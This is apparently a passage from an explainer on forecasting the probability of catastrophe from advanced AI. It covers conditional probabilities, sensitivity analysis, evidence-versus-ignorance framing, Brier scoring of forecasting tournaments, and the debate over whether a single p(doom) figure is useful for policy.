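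For the fifth question, a reader can calculate the probability that two things both happen, starting from each in turn. In the table, early arrival with strong coordination has a probability of 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. Strong coordination has a probability of 32% overall, so the probability of early arrival given strong coordination must be 8% / 32% = 25%. Someone who puts it at 40% gets 0.32 × 0.4 = 12.8% for the combination instead of 8%. A reader who compares only the totals could miss this error, because ignoring the link between date and coordination barely changes the starting total.

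Carlsmith's 2021 estimate does well on the first two questions because it sets a horizon of 2070 and states a condition for every premise. It does less well on the third because his premises leave out some routes to catastrophe, which he acknowledged by calling the result a lower bound. His 2022 note raised the total to above 10% but gave no new figures for the premises, so it fails the fourth.

### How much of the number is ignorance

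An estimate can pass all five tests and still rest on very little evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't, with the remainder counted as ignorance.

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star, which Lohn calls "Belief", is 1/6. The evidence against is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. "Plausibility" is 1 minus the evidence against, or 4/6. To get a probability, Lohn divides the evidence for by the total evidence for and against, which gives 1/3.

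By this method, two people could both report a 25% probability of catastrophe for very different reasons. One might have 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance, and the other 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. The first person has little left to learn, while a single good study could change the second person's mind completely.

The questions are more useful than the arithmetic. Splitting the ignorance evenly would give almost 50% in the second case, not 25%. Lohn also shows that methods for combining experts' estimates can give very different results. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and the rest is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, their combined Belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming.

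### Which inputs matter most

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the total changes when an input does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, recommends it for the influential models of AI timelines, which outsiders have rarely tested. In the three-factor table, where the total is 22.9%, we can raise one input by ten percentage points, recalculate the total, then restore that input and repeat with the next.

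| Input | From | To | Change in the total, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment is hard | 50% | 60% | +3.3 |
| Risk if late, hard, weak | 40% | 50% | +1.8 |
| Risk if late, easy, weak | 6% | 16% | +1.8 |
| Risk if early, hard, weak | 60% | 70% | +1.6 |
| Risk if early, easy, weak | 10% | 20% | +1.6 |
| Chance of early arrival | 40% | 50% | +1.4 |
| Risk if late, hard, strong | 15% | 25% | +1.2 |
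| Risk if late, easy, strong | 2% | 12% | +1.2 |
| Chance of strong coordination if late | 40% | 50% | −0.9 |
| Chance of strong coordination if early | 20% | 30% | −0.7 |
| Risk if early, hard, strong | 30% | 40% | +0.4 |
| Risk if early, easy, strong | 5% | 15% | +0.4 |

The chance that alignment is hard affects the total by far the most. Changing it by ten percentage points moves the total more than twice as much as changing the chance of early arrival by ten points.

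But ten points is a much bigger change for some inputs than for others. Raising a risk from 6% to 16%, for example, nearly triples it. So it helps to repeat the exercise with the range the person finds believable for each input. If the risk for late arrival, easy alignment and weak coordination could be anywhere from 2% to 12%, the total varies by only 1.8 points. If the chance of hard alignment could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the total varies by 20 points, from 12.9% to 32.9%.

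Changing one input at a time also misses errors that several inputs share. Someone who is too optimistic about one of the four hard-alignment risks is probably too optimistic about the others. Raising all four by ten points adds 5.0 points to the total, more than changing any single input does.

The ranking helps to show where more evidence would be most useful, but that also depends on how much the available evidence could change each estimate. A study that could change the chance of hard alignment by 20 percentage points would change the total by 6.7 points. If the available tests are so ambiguous that they could change that chance by only five points, the total would change by 1.7 points. A timelines study that could change the chance of early arrival by 30 points would then be more useful, because it would change the total by 4.3 points.

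This ranking covers what to find out, which can differ from what to do. No policy can change whether alignment is hard, because the table defines difficulty as a fact about the problem. But governments can change the chance of strong coordination, and researchers can lower the risks in the hard cases.

The ranking has to be recalculated after major news. In the hopeful update that ended at 18.5%, early arrival with easy alignment and weak coordination became the most likely case, at 29.6%. Raising the risk in that case by ten points would now add 3.0 points to the total, almost as much as the 3.5 from ten points on hard alignment. Someone who accepts that update should think harder about what could go wrong even if alignment is easy, such as deliberate misuse.

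### Writing down updates in advance

Before news arrives, a forecaster can record an event, a deadline, the chance that the event happens by then, and what the total would be if it does and if it doesn't. Suppose the event is that the United States has a law in force by the end of 2027 that lets the government block the release of dangerous AI. The forecaster thinks this has a 50% chance if coordination will be strong when the AI arrives and a 20% chance if it will be weak. Under the original table, the law's overall chance is 30%. The total would fall to 19.0% if the law comes into force and rise to 24.6% if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these average to 22.9%, which must match the total before the news.

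If the law comes into force and the forecaster still reports 22%, they have to explain why. They may have a good reason, such as a loophole that exempts the largest companies, but the record makes it harder to invent a reason afterward.

The event has to be precise enough that nobody can argue about whether it happened. McCaslin and colleagues turned the worry about AI shutting people out of ordinary life into a list of thresholds, one of which is AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. They hope to follow up from 2030, as their questions begin to resolve, to see whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. Anyone can make the same kind of forecast in the team's public question series on Metaculus, which pairs AI extinction by 2100 with four earlier indicators.

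Sarma and colleagues suggest similar signals for governments. For example, they say planners should revise any assumption of long timelines if AI can complete software projects that take several weeks on its own, or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Judging by Redwood Research's experiments, AI had arguably met the first condition by early 2026 for tasks that are easy to check. Sarma and colleagues warn against tying automatic responses to such signals, because people argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and past milestones did not change policy much.

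### Scoring the parts

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but many of the forecasts behind it can be scored. A common measure is the Brier score:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A 30% forecast for the law scores 0.49 if it comes into force and 0.09 if it doesn't. One score means little, but an average over many questions shows who tends to be right. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. In the three-factor table, early arrival can be scored by the end of 2030 and coordination when the AI arrives, but alignment difficulty may never get a clear answer.

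The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in 2025, covers the first results from its 2022 tournament. The 169 participants answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes. They clearly underestimated AI. On three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and domain experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, expecting machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as machines really did.

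Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat extending the trend either.

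The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. The tournament therefore gives no reason to trust either the worried or the unworried participants more. With only 38 questions, few of them about AI, the comparison could easily have missed a weak correlation. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

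People more interested in AI made better forecasts over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of 421 people, three quarters of whom thought there was more than a 10% chance that highly capable AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | 40% | 40.7% |
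| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The first four rows are mainly evidence about people's timelines. The last is mainly about coordination, because governments act more readily when voters are worried. A forecaster can be good at forecasting one and bad at forecasting the other. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate overall than those who expected them later.

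None of this tests an estimate of the probability of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains why a good forecasting record on other questions doesn't carry over to this one. A superforecaster's 17% for a ceasefire is informative because they have given the same probability to hundreds of other events, and about 17% of those happened. There is no similar collection of AI catastrophes to check their estimates against.

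Very small probabilities are even harder to check. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes two hypothetical forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better Brier score.

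That number is so large partly because the two forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand questions would be enough, or about a thousand if every event had a true probability below 1%. No existing tournament on AI has close to a thousand questions, so we can't tell from a forecaster's record whether their 1% for extinction should have been 0.01%.

### Is one total worth tracking?

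Some people who worry a great deal about AI think the combined probability gets too much attention. When a new safety result appears, people may argue about whether it raises or lowers the probability of doom and never discuss the result itself. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that people with the same number may have wildly different models of the world. He would rather know the probability given some action, or the minimum policy someone thinks would prevent extinction. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a government official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular decision would change that chance.

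Another objection is that a more precise estimate wouldn't change anyone's priorities. According to *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy*, a 1% chance of catastrophe this century is enough to make AI the most important existential risk, and the list of useful safety projects would be much the same at 1% as at 99%. The first claim depends on the other risks being smaller. Toby Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 3% this century, so if that figure is right, a 1% risk from AI would not be the largest.

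In the comments on that post, someone who works on setting priorities replied that a credible total would be worth more than billions of dollars spent on reducing risk. It would help people divide budgets between AI and other dangers, decide whether racing a rival is worse than losing to one, and judge how long to delay a release for testing.

Whether delaying AI for safety work improves humanity's chance of survival can depend on the total risk from AI. Suppose a year of safety work would remove a tenth of that risk, while other disasters have a 0.5% chance of destroying humanity during the year. If the AI risk is 20%, waiting raises the chance of surviving both from 80% to 0.995 × 82% = 81.6%. If the AI risk is 1%, waiting lowers it from 99% to 0.995 × 99.1% = 98.6%.

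A commenter in the same discussion argued that only the change in risk matters, since cutting the risk from 99% to 90% and cutting it from 10% to 1% both make the future ten times as valuable in expectation. That is wrong about the second cut, which raises the chance of survival only from 90% to 99%. But both cuts add nine percentage points to the chance of survival. A choice between two projects should depend on how many points each would add, which can't be worked out from the starting total risk.

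A stated number also makes mistakes easier to find. Robins multiplied probabilities by factors meant for odds, and readers could see this only because he published his calculation. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking for someone's number to learn quickly where they stand, and then asking why. Someone who says 1% may need to hear the basic arguments, while someone who says 80% may disagree only about what to do. According to the post, the number is much less useful when both people already know the arguments.

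The critics are right about some public policies and about choosing safety projects, where the factors and the likely effect of each project matter more than the total. On policy, Sarma and colleagues point out that expert staff and the ability to test AI systems are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. The defenders are right about budgets that cover several risks and about how long to delay, although a rough figure may be enough for both.

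It is harder to say whether such an estimate can justify laws that restrict people. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that companies may find these forecasts helpful, but argues that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it limits, for example, the open release of AI models. A figure of 20% is not such a reason on its own, though the evidence behind the factors could be. A government that declines to act is also relying on some view of the risk.

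*A case for nuanced risk assessment* suggests that policymakers pay less attention to the exact spread of forecasts and more to the early signs of catastrophe and how much risk they are willing to accept. A government that would block any system with more than a 1% risk of catastrophe needs to know whether the concerned experts (median 20%) or the skeptics (0.12%) are closer to the truth, but not whether the right figure is 18.5% or 24.3%.
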